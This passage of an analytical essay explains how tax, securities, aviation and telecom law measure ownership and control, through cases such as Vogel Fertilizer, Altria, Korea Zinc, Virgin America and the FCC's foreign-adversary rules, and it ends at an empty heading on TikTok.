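Arthur Vogel owned 77.49 percent of Vogel Fertilizer, an Iowa company that sold farm products. Richard Crain, who was not related to him, owned the other 22.51 percent. Vogel also held 87.5 percent of the votes in Vogel Popcorn and more than 90 percent of its value, while Crain owned no shares in it. Vogel Fertilizer asked for a tax refund for 1973 to 1975, arguing that the two companies were not a group.

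The brother-sister test was stricter then. Besides the 50 percent test of identical ownership, it required five or fewer people to own at least 80 percent of each company. Vogel met the 50 percent test alone, since his smaller stake was 77.49 percent, but the companies met the 80 percent test only if Crain's shares were counted too. A Treasury regulation allowed them to be counted by letting the owners meet the 80 percent test "singly or in combination".

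The Supreme Court rejected the regulation by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan reasoned that Congress was looking for companies with common owners, and that Crain's stake in Fertilizer was no evidence of a connection with Popcorn. If his shares counted, the 80 percent test would show only that each company had few shareholders. Brennan looked instead for "the sameness of that small number", a phrase he took from a lower-court judge. He also relied on the Treasury's 1969 explanation to Congress, which referred to the same five or fewer people owning 80 percent of each company.

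Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought the law could be read this way but did not have to be. In his view, the 50 percent test already measured the overlap between the companies, so the 80 percent test could reasonably be used just to confirm that each had few owners. Because the text allowed both readings, he would have left the choice to the tax authorities.

The government also objected that, on the Court's view, a single share could decide the case, because all of Crain's Fertilizer stake would have counted if he had owned one share in Popcorn. Brennan replied that any numerical test has a sharp cutoff, and that nobody would buy a share to create a group and lose a tax benefit. But he did not address the possibility that a shareholder who already had one share could sell it to escape a group.

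His final and stronger point is that a shareholder with even one share in the second company would know it existed, so the grouping would not surprise him. Without the requirement that each shareholder own stock in both companies, Fertilizer could lose its exemption because of Vogel's popcorn business, and Crain would bear more than a fifth of the cost.

The Court's reading follows the text of the statute more closely than it reflects who actually controlled the companies. Vogel held the rest of Popcorn's voting stock as trustee of a family trust, and under the attribution rules those shares did not count as his. He therefore had legal title to all of Popcorn's voting stock and more than three-quarters of the votes in the other company, but the law treated the two companies as unconnected.

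In 2004 Congress removed the 80 percent test for the tax benefits that the controlled-group rules were originally meant to limit, so Vogel's stakes alone would now be enough. The older double test still applies under other laws that borrow the definition. On the same facts, the two companies could therefore be one group for those tax benefits and separate employers under the pension rules.

### Foreign sister companies after 2017

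Downward attribution caused more trouble in international tax. A foreign company is a "controlled foreign corporation" (CFC) if US shareholders who each own at least 10 percent of it together own more than half, by votes or value. Those shareholders owe US tax on their share of some of its profits even if it pays them no dividend. Until 2017, section 958(b)(4) of the Internal Revenue Code prevented downward attribution from treating a US person as the owner of a foreign person's shares.

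Congress repealed that protection to deal with inversions, in which an American company merges with a foreign one that becomes its parent. The American company's foreign subsidiary could then sell enough shares to the new parent to stop being a CFC, as the Congressional Research Service's *Changes To International Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) explains. After the repeal, the parent's shares also counted as the American company's, so the subsidiary remained a CFC.

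The repeal also affected foreign groups that had never inverted. Suppose a Belgian brewer has always owned one subsidiary in Ohio and another in Brazil. The Ohio company has no shares in the Brazilian one and no say in its affairs. But because the brewer owns all of the Ohio company, the Ohio company counts as owning all the shares the brewer owns, and the Brazilian company becomes a US-controlled foreign corporation. Withum's *International Tax Provisions Included in The One Big Beautiful Bill Act* notes that many US subsidiaries of foreign groups came to count as owners of their sister companies this way and took on new reporting duties.

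The Ohio company would usually owe no tax on the Brazilian profits, because the tax is based on real ownership, not constructive ownership. An American investor with a real stake in the brewer could owe it. Altria, a Virginia company, was in this position with its stake of about 10.2 percent in the Belgian brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev. The brewer's foreign subsidiaries became CFCs because its US subsidiaries counted as owning them, and Altria's stake was just large enough to make it liable. Altria paid $38,002,682 for 2017 and sued for a refund.

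In *Altria Group, Inc. v. United States*, Altria argued that it controlled neither the brewer nor the subsidiaries. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia found the statute unambiguous, refused to add a control requirement that was not in the text, and ruled for the government without a trial. Mealey's *Judge Dismisses Final Claims In Altria's Foreign Profits Tax Challenge* (2026) reports that Altria expects to appeal.

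Congress had already changed the law before that ruling, which came in September 2025. The tax act of July 4, 2025 restored section 958(b)(4) for foreign companies' tax years beginning after 2025. Jenn (2025), in *Understanding New Code Sec. 951B and When It Matters*, describes this as one of the act's most significant reversals of the 2017 reform. The Congressional Research Service estimates the cost at $3.4 billion, but that figure does not show how much of the lost revenue would have come from misfires like Altria's rather than real avoidance.

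The act keeps downward attribution for a narrower class of owners in section 951B of the Internal Revenue Code, *Amounts included in gross income of foreign controlled United States shareholders* (2025). According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal statutes, the new section replaces the usual 10 percent threshold with "more than 50%" and counts shares without applying section 958(b)(4).

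Suppose after an inversion the American company keeps 45 percent of its old foreign subsidiary and the new foreign parent takes 55 percent. Under the ordinary rules, the subsidiary is no longer a CFC. Under section 951B, the American company is also treated as owning the parent's 55 percent, which brings its total to 100 percent, and it owes tax on the 45 percent it actually owns. An investor in Altria's position, with 10.2 percent of the parent, is far below the new threshold. The Ohio company still counts as owning its Brazilian sister under this test, and the Treasury has to decide what the Ohio company must report.

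### Certainty and fit

The *Altria* ruling shows how much work a mechanical rule saves. The judge could accept everything Altria alleged about its lack of influence and still decide the case from the ownership percentages. The rule also let Altria calculate its tax when it filed its return. An enquiry into who actually ran each foreign subsidiary would have taken far longer and could have reached a different answer for each one.

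The same feature explains the poor fit. Because the rule does not test for control, a company cannot escape it by showing that it has none. An error in the formula therefore affects everyone it covers until the legislature corrects it. In this case the correction took more than seven years and was not retroactive to 2017.

The section 1563 exception for spouses with separate businesses fits the facts better. It is also a list of fixed conditions, but it takes account of who manages the company, which someone has to check.

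It is less clear how well mechanical rules prevent avoidance. The Supreme Court said in *Vogel* that the objective tests had proved more effective than the older enquiry into motive, but it cited a 1972 law review article and gave no figures. Congress also kept the older purpose-based provisions, one of which lets the Treasury refuse a tax benefit when someone acquired a company to avoid income tax.

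## Measuring control when votes exceed investment

The US tax tests for controlled groups and CFCs measure a stake by votes or by value. In a company with one class of shares and no other companies above it, the two percentages are the same. But many large companies have a controller whose share of the votes (voting rights) far exceeds their share of the profits (cash-flow rights). *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) describes three structures that produce this gap and shows that each can make it as wide as the controller likes. A test based on value will miss such controllers. A test based on votes will catch more of them, but different ways of counting votes through a chain of companies can give very different results.

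### Three ways to keep the votes

A company with dual-class shares issues shares that carry different numbers of votes. Suppose a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the public holds the other 90, with one vote each. She has 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6 percent, but only 10 percent of the profits. Real gaps can be wider. In figures from 1990 that Bebchuk and colleagues cite, the main holding company of Sweden's Wallenberg family had about 95 percent of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux but less than 7 percent of its equity.

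A pyramid needs only ordinary shares. The controller owns part of one company, which owns part of a second, and so on down to the company that runs the business. If s₁ is the controller's fraction of the first company, s₂ the first company's fraction of the second, and so on through n companies, the controller's share of the last company's cash flow is

α = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

The controller keeps command as long as every stake in the chain is at least one half, or one share more than half if a tie is not enough. Suppose a family owns half of Top, which owns half of Middle, which owns half of Bottom. If Bottom pays out $100 million, Middle receives $50 million, Top $25 million, and the family $12.5 million. The family therefore directs Bottom while receiving only 12.5 percent of its cash flow. With seven companies in the chain, the family could direct the last one while receiving less than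 1 percent.

In a cross-holding, companies own shares in each other. Take two companies that each own a fraction h of the other, and a controller who owns a fraction s of both. She can tell each company's managers how to vote its shares in the other, so she has a majority if s + h is more than one half. Her share of the cash flow is

α = s / (1 − h).

A controlling shareholder's share of the cash flow is s/(1 − h), where s is her direct stake and h is the fraction of shares that the group's companies hold in each other. The denominator is 1 − h because dividends on the cross-held shares go back into the group, so money leaves only through the remaining shares. With a direct stake of 10 percent and cross-holdings of 41 percent, she controls 51 percent of the votes but receives 10/59, or about 17 percent, of the cash flow.

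### Counting the votes in a chain

Suppose a family owns 51 percent of company A, which owns 30 percent of company B. The family's share of B's cash flow is the product of the two stakes, 15.3 percent.

The weakest-link measure instead takes the smallest percentage in the chain, which here is 30 percent. Like OFAC's recursive count, it attributes A's whole stake in B to the family in this example, but it would not drop to zero if the family owned only 49 percent of A. Where several chains lead to the same company, the analyst adds their weakest links together.

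Unlike either calculation, the Shapley-Shubik index takes account of who owns the rest of B. It assumes that shareholders join in support of a proposal one at a time, and it defines a holder's power as the fraction of all possible orders in which that holder's votes turn the proposal from losing to winning. Suppose three people hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of a company. The first to join never has a majority, the second always completes one, and the third is never needed. Each person comes second in two of the six orders, so each has one third of the power. The holder with 2 percent is as powerful as the others because any two holders can outvote the third.

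The table shows all three measures for the family's position in B. Since 51 percent gives the family full control of A, the family's index in B is the same as A's.

| Owners of B's other 70 percent | Product | Weakest link | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 15.3% | 30% | 0% |
| Two rivals with 35% each | 15.3% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Very many tiny shareholders | 15.3% | 30% | 42.9% |

The last figure is A's 30 percent divided by the others' 70 percent. The index approaches this ratio as each of the other holdings becomes very small.

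The product measures investment accurately but control poorly. It stays at 15.3 percent whether the family can run B or has no say at all. The weakest link also overstates the family's control in the first row, where one rival decides everything. It also attributes votes to people who have no power higher in the chain. Someone with 10 percent of A would appear to have 10 percent of the votes in B, even if another owner held the other 90 percent of A and decided how it voted. Researchers can reduce this error by following a chain only where each stake passes a cut-off, such as 20 percent, but then the results depend on the cut-off.

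The index needs a full list of shareholders, which is often unavailable, and it treats every order of joining as equally likely. If the holder with 2 percent always votes with her brother, who has 49, together they have all the power, but the index gives each a third unless the analyst knows to merge their holdings. The index also assumes that everyone votes. In the last row, if holders of 59 percent of B's shares turn up, A's 30 percent is a majority and the family controls the meeting, although its index is below one half. No measure based only on percentages can account for voting alliances or turnout.

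### How widespread these structures are

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998), in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, tried to identify the ultimate controlling shareholders of large companies in 27 wealthy economies. Relatively few of the companies had widely dispersed owners, except where the law protected shareholders very well. Families or the state usually controlled the companies and had power well beyond their cash-flow rights, mainly through pyramids and participating in management. A family member who is chief executive adds to the family's control without adding a vote, so none of the three measures would include this added control.

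Pollock's *A Few Wealthy Families Control a Large Fraction of Many Economies* cites Claessens, Djankov and Lang (2000), who studied East Asia and found that the wealthiest family controlled 17.1 percent of stock market value in the Philippines, 16.6 percent in Indonesia and 11.4 percent in South Korea. The top fifteen families controlled corporate assets worth 84 percent of GDP in Hong Kong and 76.2 percent in Malaysia. These GDP figures are less informative because they compare a stock of assets with a year's output, so they don't measure the families' share of the economy.

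Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, attempted the same exercise for the whole world. They took 43,060 transnational corporations from a 2007 database and traced every chain of ownership leading to and from them. The resulting network had 600,508 members and about a million shareholdings. In their simplest model, a majority shareholder has full control of a company and everyone else has none. A holder's "network control" is then the revenue of the companies it controls, plus whatever those companies control in turn:

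cᵢ = Σ Cᵢⱼ vⱼ + Σ Cᵢⱼ cⱼ, summing over all j,

where Cᵢⱼ is i's control over company j and vⱼ is j's revenue. In a loop of cross-holdings this formula can credit a company with the same revenue many times over, so they developed a method to correct for it.

"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 holders had 80 percent of the control over the revenue of transnational corporations. These holders made up 0.61 percent of the holders and companies in the ranking, while 80 percent of the revenue itself was spread over 4.35 percent. A group of 147 companies with shares in one another had almost full control over itself and nearly 40 percent of the total control over the corporations' revenue. Financial firms made up three-quarters of the densely connected core to which the group belonged.

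Vitali and colleagues call the 147 companies an economic "super-entity", but acknowledge that no study had shown them acting as a bloc. They also mention the objection that financial institutions generally don't buy shares to control companies. They reply that there is evidence on both sides, and that the top holders are at least in a position to exert considerable control. This claim is weaker than the term "super-entity" suggests, since a fund manager may hold shares on behalf of millions of savers and seldom use the votes to choose a company's strategy.

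The study's main defence of its concentration figures is that three models of control produced similar results. But all three infer control from ownership percentages, so their agreement cannot show that those percentages reliably indicate who makes the decisions. The study is better evidence of how concentrated potential voting power was in 2007 than of who ran the world's companies.

### The case against, and the case for dual-class shares

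A controller with a small stake bears little of the cost of a bad decision. Suppose a company can build one of two factories. The first would create $100 million of value, but the controller would take $3 million of that for herself, for instance through an inflated contract with another of her businesses. The second would create $115 million and give her nothing extra. If she has half of the cash-flow rights, the first factory is worth $51.5 million to her and the second $57.5 million, so she builds the second. If she has 12.5 percent, the first is worth about $15.1 million to her and the second about $14.4 million, so she builds the first, which creates $15 million less value.

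Bebchuk and colleagues give the general condition. If V is a project's total value and ΔB the extra private benefit from the worse one, the controller picks it whenever

V(better) − V(worse) < ((1 − α) / α) × ΔB.

The multiplier is 1 when α is 50 percent, 7 when it is 12.5 percent and 9 when it is 10 percent, so the incentive worsens much faster as the stake becomes very small. A controller with few cash-flow rights also has reason to keep an unprofitable business that she should sell, and shareholders cannot remove her through a takeover. Whether she behaves this way depends on other restraints, such as how well courts protect minority shareholders and how much the family cares about its reputation.

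Some evidence suggests that investors expect trouble when votes exceed investment. Bennedsen and Nielsen (2004), in *Separating the Impact of Dual Class Shares, Pyramids and Cross-ownership*, studied more than 4,000 listed companies in 14 West European countries and found lower company values where voting power was out of proportion to investment. The effect was larger for dual-class shares than for pyramids or cross-holdings, and smaller where the law protected investors better. Since companies choose their own structures, part of the difference may come from the kind of owner who wants extra votes rather than from the votes themselves.

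The usual argument for dual-class shares is that they let a founder raise money from the public without giving up a plan that takes years to pay off. With one vote per share, she might lose the company to a buyer during a bad year. Public investors can read the company's charter before they buy and offer less for shares with few votes, so the founder pays at least part of the expected cost when she sells them. The structure is also easy to examine, because an official can find the votes in one company's documents, whereas a pyramid might run through several countries.

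Bebchuk and colleagues, citing the published version of La Porta's study, report that controllers typically keep a larger stake than the legal minimum, even where dual-class shares are common. This could be restraint, or investors might refuse to buy shares if the gap between the controller's votes and investment were wider. The argument for using extra votes to protect a founder's plan is persuasive while she is carrying it out, but much less so once her grandchildren inherit those votes with the shares. A time limit on the extra votes would preserve most of the benefit.

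Pyramids also have a financing explanation. Almeida and Wolfenzon, in *A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups*, point out that a family can use the retained profits of a company it already controls to start another, which helps when outside money is expensive. In their model, though, pyramids are most attractive when the family is expected to divert a large part of the new company's returns, so this explanation offers minority shareholders little reassurance.

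### Limiting pyramids in Israel

*Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups* (Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh, 2020) compares attempts to break up such groups in four countries. The United States limited the number of layers in public utility groups from 1935 and taxed dividends each time they passed from one company to another. Its pyramids had largely disappeared by 1950. In Japan, the American occupation authorities confiscated the controlling families' shares and abolished holding companies, but banks and other companies began building cross-holdings within a few years. Hamdani and his co-authors call their conclusions tentative because they studied only four countries, which they did not choose at random.

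Israel adopted its Concentration Law in 2013, after cost-of-living protests and defaults by some indebted business groups. The law limited the number of layers of listed companies and barred large groups from controlling both major financial institutions and major non-financial businesses. The Times of Israel's *New law makes business ‘pyramids’ history* reports that holding companies had four to six years to sell what they could no longer keep.

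Under the pyramid formula, limiting the number of layers raises the minimum share of the lowest company's cash flow that a controller must hold. If control requires half of each company, that minimum is 25 percent with two companies in the chain and 12.5 percent with three. The limit is less effective where smaller stakes are enough for control in practice. If 30 percent is enough at each level, the controller of a two-company chain needs only 9 percent of the cash flow.

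The Israel Securities Authority counted 67 companies in the third to fifth layers of Israeli pyramids in 2010 and 13 in September 2017, according to XBMA, a website on cross-border mergers. Hamdani and colleagues find that by 2019 there were far fewer groups than in 2012, and that the remaining groups had fewer layers and smaller gaps between control and cash flow. However, some families had rearranged their holdings to comply with the law while still controlling the same number of businesses.

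It's harder to say how much of the change was due to the law. A Knesset research paper cites a stock exchange count of 29 companies that changed their ownership structure between 2013 and 2019, 14 of which attributed the change to the law. Israel also restricted the groups' borrowing in the same period, which may explain some of the change. The count of 14 could be too low, since companies may have reasons not to mention that a law forced them to act, but it is a useful check on the larger before-and-after figures.

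### Korea's ban on circular holdings

Korean family groups, or chaebol, have often used loops of shareholdings. Korea's Fair Trade Act, in the English text provided by the US trade office (USTR), defines a circular shareholding as a chain of at least three shareholdings among affiliates. The Act bans these loops only in the larger groups. Kim Beom-ju (2026), in *대기업집단 102곳으로 확대*, counts 47 such groups, each with assets of at least 12 trillion won, among the 102 groups large enough to have to disclose their structure.

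The number of loops is a weak measure because one shareholding can belong to hundreds of them, and selling it would remove them all. In the newest figures, Kim Hyun-gu (2026) reports in *대기업 총수일가 지분 3.5%인데 내부지분율 61.4%* that the number of loops in groups with a controlling owner fell from 1,435 to 233 in a year. One group, Sajo, removed 1,206 and still has 220. Outside Sajo the count rose from 9 to 13, although two other groups removed all of theirs.

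The families directly own 3.5 percent of their groups' companies on average, while the families, affiliates and other related holders together own 61.4 percent. The figures barely changed from the year before, when they were 3.7 percent and about 62 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Release of Share Ownership Status* (2025). The regulator, Korea's Fair Trade Commission, measures the gap between ownership and control as the difference between the two shares. This exaggerates the gap, because the 3.5 percent leaves out the families' cash-flow rights through affiliates. In the three-level pyramid above, the family has no direct stake in Bottom but still receives 12.5 percent of its payouts.

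Many groups have meanwhile moved to a holding company structure, which is itself a pyramid. The Asia Business Daily (2025) counts 45 such groups with a controlling shareholder, up from 8 in 2016, and 32 cases in which holding companies invested in Korean affiliates through affiliates abroad. The government encouraged the move to make ownership easier to follow. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea chaebol internal trading reaches 841 trillion won in 2025, FTC says* (2026) reports that the move has had limited success in curbing trade between affiliates.

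The fight over the metals company Korea Zinc shows how one side in a control dispute can use such rules against the other. Its largest shareholder, Young Poong, held about 25.4 percent and was trying to take control from the chairman, Choi Yun-beom. Kim Hee-ri (2026) explains in *고려아연 임시주총서 영풍 의결권 제한은 위법* that under Korea's Commercial Act, if company A's stake in company B reaches 10 percent, directly or through subsidiaries, B can no longer vote its shares in A. In January 2025, the day before a shareholders' meeting, Choi's side transferred 10.3 percent of Young Poong to Sun Metals, an Australian company in the Korea Zinc group. Korea Zinc then refused to count Young Poong's votes, and the chairman's proposals passed.

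The transfer also created a loop of shareholdings from Korea Zinc through Sun Metals and Young Poong back to Korea Zinc. The ban on circular holdings apparently did not apply, because it covers only loops through domestic affiliates. The Asia Business Daily's *Regulation of Circular Shareholding of Korea Zinc under the Fair Trade Act* reports that Economic Reform Solidarity, a Korean campaign group, argued that the deal defeated the Act's purpose without breaching its wording.

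Sun Metals' foreign status then worked against Korea Zinc under the other law, the Commercial Act. On August 28, 2026, the Supreme Court held that an Australian proprietary company was not equivalent to a Korean joint-stock company (Hur, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules "KoreaZinc's Restriction on Youngpoong's Voting Rights Was Unlawful"*). Sun Metals therefore did not count as a subsidiary under the Act, and Korea Zinc had no right to cancel Youngpoong's votes. The ruling came 19 months after the meeting. Korea Zinc says it does not affect the present board, whose authority comes from a later meeting that the courts upheld.

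Young Poong had responded in March 2025 by moving its Korea Zinc shares into a new subsidiary of its own. This created another loop, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fair Trade Commission Launches On-Site Investigation into Young Poong Amid Management Dispute*. The Commission investigated that loop too. At the end of August 2026, the Commission had not decided whether Korea Zinc's use of foreign affiliates unlawfully circumvented the ban.

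## Finding foreign control below a majority stake

The voting measures in the previous section are based on a list of shareholders, so they leave out power that a foreign investor gains through a veto, a loan or a licence. Three US bodies test for foreign control in different ways. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security, defines control without a minimum percentage. The Department of Transportation applies fixed percentages to airlines and also makes an open-ended enquiry into who is in charge. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters and phone companies, relies mainly on percentages.

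### CFIUS and the power to decide

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) may review a purchase that could give a foreign buyer control of a US business. A finding of control only opens the review, after which the committee can clear the deal, attach conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it. Treasury Department rules issued in 2020 also let the committee review some investments that give a foreign investor access to certain information or a role in certain decisions, but not control.

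The regulation, published online as eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting a business, whether or not the holder uses it. The power can come from shares, board seats, contracts, informal arrangements or any other means. Important matters include selling the main assets, closing a factory or laboratory, approving the budget, ending significant contracts and appointing senior managers. A reviewer could apply the definition in four steps:

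1. List every right the foreign investor receives, including those in side contracts.
2. Strike out the six minority protections that do not confer control by themselves. They include the power to stop the company from selling all its assets or guaranteeing the majority investor's debts, and the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution.
3. Check whether any remaining right lets the investor decide or block an important matter.
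4. Look for ties to other foreign holders. Five foreigners with 10 percent each control a company if they financed the purchase jointly and vote as a block. If they are independent of one another, they do not.

Unlike OFAC, CFIUS needs a reason to treat investors as a group.

The regulation's own examples show how little the size of a stake matters:

| Foreign investor's stake | Rights | Control? |
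|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Can veto important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | Appoints one of seven directors and has only the listed protections | No |
| 20% | Has two listed protections and an irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No |

In another example, two limited partners each hold 49 percent of a partnership, but the general partner, with 2 percent, has sole authority over all important matters and so is the only one with control. If each limited partner can also veto major investments and choose the partnership's representatives on the boards of companies it invests in, all three have control. The Shapley-Shubik index would divide a fixed amount of power among them. CFIUS doesn't need to, because it wants to know whether a foreigner has enough power to cause harm, even if someone else has as much.

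The listed protections mostly prevent a majority investor from taking value that belongs to the minority, while a veto over dismissing executives affects how the company operates. Some rights do both. An investor might want a veto over the budget to prevent waste, but could also use it to block funding for a research programme. The regulation leaves protections outside the list to case-by-case judgment, so an investor can plan with some confidence only if its rights closely resemble the listed examples.

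The law firm Pillsbury calls the approach "functional" and says it "eschews bright lines". Courts often make an open standard more predictable by publishing their reasoning, but CFIUS does not publish its reasoning in individual cases and must keep parties' filings confidential. The affected company can also struggle to learn the case against it. In *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up wind farm projects in Oregon should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it.

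### Virgin America's citizenship

An airline must be a US citizen to fly domestic routes in the United States. According to the Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2006), a company qualifies if its president and at least two-thirds of its directors and other managing officers are US citizens, US citizens own or control at least 75 percent of its votes, and US citizens have "actual control". To judge actual control, the Department weighs all the circumstances to see whether a foreigner has a substantial ability to influence the airline. This test is broader than the CFIUS test, since someone can influence a decision without the power to make or block it.

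The Department has two methods of counting foreign ownership through a chain of owners. The traditional method requires each parent company to qualify as a citizen, and a single foreign limited partner disqualifies a partnership. The more lenient method multiplies the percentages, but it applies only where the foreign investors are passive and each has a very small interest. Suppose foreign limited partners own 2 percent of a partnership that owns 75 percent of an airline. The foreign stake is 1.5 percent under the lenient method and the full 75 percent under the traditional one.

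Virgin America began in January 2004 as a Delaware company called Best Air Holdings. Richard Branson's British-based Virgin Group developed its business plan, hired its managers, arranged for its aircraft and looked for American investors. In November 2005, VAI Partners, an investment company funded mostly by hedge funds, took 75 percent of the votes. A Virgin company and two British executives from Virgin kept the rest. One of the executives, Frances Farrow, had 100 shares, but each carried about 1,545 votes, which gave her 13.6 percent of the total. The three British holders together had 283,951 of 1,135,804 votes, exactly the quarter that the statute allowed.

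Virgin America applied for its certificate in December 2005, and a year later the Department proposed to refuse it. Several of the funds behind VAI were Cayman Islands companies or had foreign partners, so under the traditional method neither VAI nor the airline was a US citizen. The Department also found that the Virgin Group had actual control, and it placed the licence to use the Virgin name "at the very heart of this matter".

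Virgin America offered extensive changes in January 2007. In March, the Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007) accepted most of them and proposed more. The department's *Final Order* (2007) approved the airline in May, subject to the conditions below.

| The Department's concern | What it accepted |
|---|---|
| Foreign investors in the funds behind VAI | Separate funds or share classes that exclude them from any interest in the airline |
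| Branson had chosen the chief executive, Frederick Reid | Reid to leave within six months, with up to three more months as a consultant |
| Virgin's influence over the board | Two Virgin directors, down from three, and no right to appoint members of the pay committee |
| Virgin's loans came with vetoes | No vetoes over dividends, certain new borrowing or fundamental changes to the business |
| The brand licence restricted where and with whom the airline could fly | Freedom to operate without the Virgin name, even against Virgin Atlantic, and without royalties on those flights |
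| Virgin could vote its shares | A trustee votes them, and follows the other shareholders' votes when the American investors' directors see a conflict of interest |

The Department let stand one unusual restriction in the licence, which barred Virgin America from flying above 85,000 feet. It did not consider this onerous, given Virgin's plans for suborbital flights.

The parties disagreed over how much the airline's history should matter. Virgin America argued that citizenship depended on who controlled the airline when it received its certificate, and that its American investors had examined Reid for ten months before keeping him. The Department agreed that Reid's US citizenship satisfied the nationality rule, but regarded his long association with Virgin as evidence of foreign control. The flight attendants' union later objected that the airline would not exist without Virgin's money. The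 Department accepted that Virgin had created and financed the airline, but found that the changes had removed Virgin's power to control it. That finding is sensible if the test is present control, but it is harder to reconcile with Reid's removal. A manager may stay loyal to the person who hired him after every formal link has ended, but a manager who is no longer loyal has almost no way to prove it.

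Funding tied the Virgin Group more tangibly to the company. By January 2007 Virgin had supplied about $233 million of the $243 million that the owners had put in, nearly all of it as loans. The financing plan would reduce its share to $88.4 million of $207.3 million before flights began. The Department of Transportation concluded that, without the vetoes, the remaining debt did not give Virgin too much control. That may underestimate a lender's influence when the borrower will need more money later, although the Department required advance notice of further loans from Virgin.

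CAPA's *Virgin America remains a U.S. citizen, DOT finds* (2010) reports that the Department reviewed the airline again and found in January 2010 that it was still under American control. Business Travel News' *DOT affirmed Virgin America's eligibility to operate domestic U.S. service* adds that the airline had agreed to further changes and promised to find new capital outside the Virgin Group. The 2007 conditions evidently had not settled the airline's funding for good.

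The case was hard to predict. Travel Weekly's *DOT ruling says Virgin America is a faux American* noted after the first order that the Department rarely reversed its tentative decisions. The Department had proposed to clarify its policy in *Actual Control of U.S. Air Carriers* (2006), but withdrew the proposal before deciding the case. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that Virgin America already had 169 employees and nine aircraft when the first order came. The final order came five months later.

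Still, the process was more open than a CFIUS review. The Department published its reasoning, although it redacted many contract terms, and lawyers for rival airlines could read the confidential documents. The rivals had an interest in keeping a competitor out, but they found real defects. The pilots' union pointed out that the airline would have little reason to operate flights without the Virgin name if it had to pay royalties on them anyway. The Department then required Virgin to give up those royalties.

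### Telecom licences and foreign adversaries

Section 310(b) of the Communications Act covers broadcast, telephone and some aviation radio licences. Mondaq's *FCC's January Actions Intensify National Security and Foreign Ownership Oversight* summarises its two limits: foreigners may own up to 20 percent of a licensee directly, and up to 25 percent of a US parent that controls it. A company needs the FCC's permission to exceed the second limit. The FCC can allow foreigners to own as much as 100 percent of the parent unless it finds this contrary to the public interest. For telephone and aviation licences, a foreigner who wants a controlling stake must therefore hold it through a US company, under FCC rules.

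A reviewer first has to identify which company's foreign ownership to measure. An FCC rule in the Federal Register (2026) calls this company the "controlling U.S. parent" and defines it as the first controlling US company above the licensee that does not hold the same kind of licence. The reviewer then adds up the foreign stakes in that parent.

Under the FCC's *How to calculate indirect equity and voting interests* (2020), an equity stake held through several companies is the product of the equity percentages along the chain, even if some links carry control. Voting stakes are calculated the same way, except that a link with at least 50 percent of the votes, or with actual control, counts as 100 percent. Suppose a Canadian investor owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 40 percent of the controlling US parent. Her equity stake is 24 percent, just under the limit. But because she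 controls the holding company, her voting stake is the full 40 percent, and the parent needs permission. If she owned 45 percent of the holding company without controlling it, both stakes would be 18 percent. By using both calculations, the FCC doesn't have to choose between measuring investment and measuring power.

In January 2026 the FCC added a separate rule for licensees controlled by a "foreign adversary". FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2026) lists the adversaries as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The rule's definition of control borrows CFIUS's language about the power to decide important matters but adds a numerical threshold. Holding at least 10 percent of a licensee's votes or equity generally counts as having this power if the holder is an adversary government, a company based in an adversary country, or a citizen of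 an adversary country who is neither a US citizen nor a US permanent resident.

Holders of the licences that the FCC considers more sensitive must state whether they are under such control. Other licensees either have to report only if they are under such control or are exempt from the initial filing. If a Chinese engineer on a US work visa owns 10 percent of a small wireless company that has to file, the company must answer "yes" even if she has no say in its affairs. It can then try to rebut the presumption of control with "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than showing that something is more likely than not. It must also disclose everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more.

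This makes it likely that some companies will be wrongly treated as under adversary control. A company does not automatically lose its licence by answering "yes", although the FCC can start revocation proceedings if it finds an unacceptable security risk. But the FCC (2026) has promised to publish a list of licensees under adversary control, and a small company might lose customers or lenders before it has shown that it does not belong on the list. The presumption would be fairer if such a company could file as "disputed" until the FCC had considered its evidence.

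The evidence for the rule is also indirect. The FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) cites the Chinese state-sponsored hackers who broke into at least eight US communications companies. The breaches show that the networks are a target, but the hackers did not need to own shares in the companies. The stronger argument is that an owner could gain access from the inside, and that the FCC cannot assess this risk without knowing who the owners are. According to *FCC Foreign Adversary Control Order Takes Effect June 9* (2026), the reporting deadlines had not been set in April. The FCC's June guide still left them to a later notice, so there were no filings by which to judge the rule's accuracy.

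### Approval with conditions

Virgin America received its certificate because it could alter the arrangements that gave Virgin power. CFIUS often handles risky investments similarly, through mitigation agreements. A foreign buyer might promise to keep certain data in the United States, appoint American directors to a security committee, or let an outside monitor inspect the business.

These agreements make a broad definition of control less disruptive, because a deal can still go ahead after CFIUS finds foreign control. They also make the outcome harder to predict, since the parties may know that CFIUS can review their transaction but not what it will demand. An investor who badly needs the deal may accept stricter conditions than the security risk justifies.

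Most of the terms remain confidential. CFIUS's annual reports to Congress count notices, investigations and mitigation agreements but do not give the facts of each case, so readers cannot tell how often the committee mistakes a passive investor for a controller. Withdrawn filings are also ambiguous, because the parties may have abandoned the deal for commercial reasons or because they expected a refusal. A better test would be to give several reviewers the same anonymised contracts, compare their findings, and then check whether the investors they classed as passive later influenced the company.

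### TikTok and the last 0.1 percent

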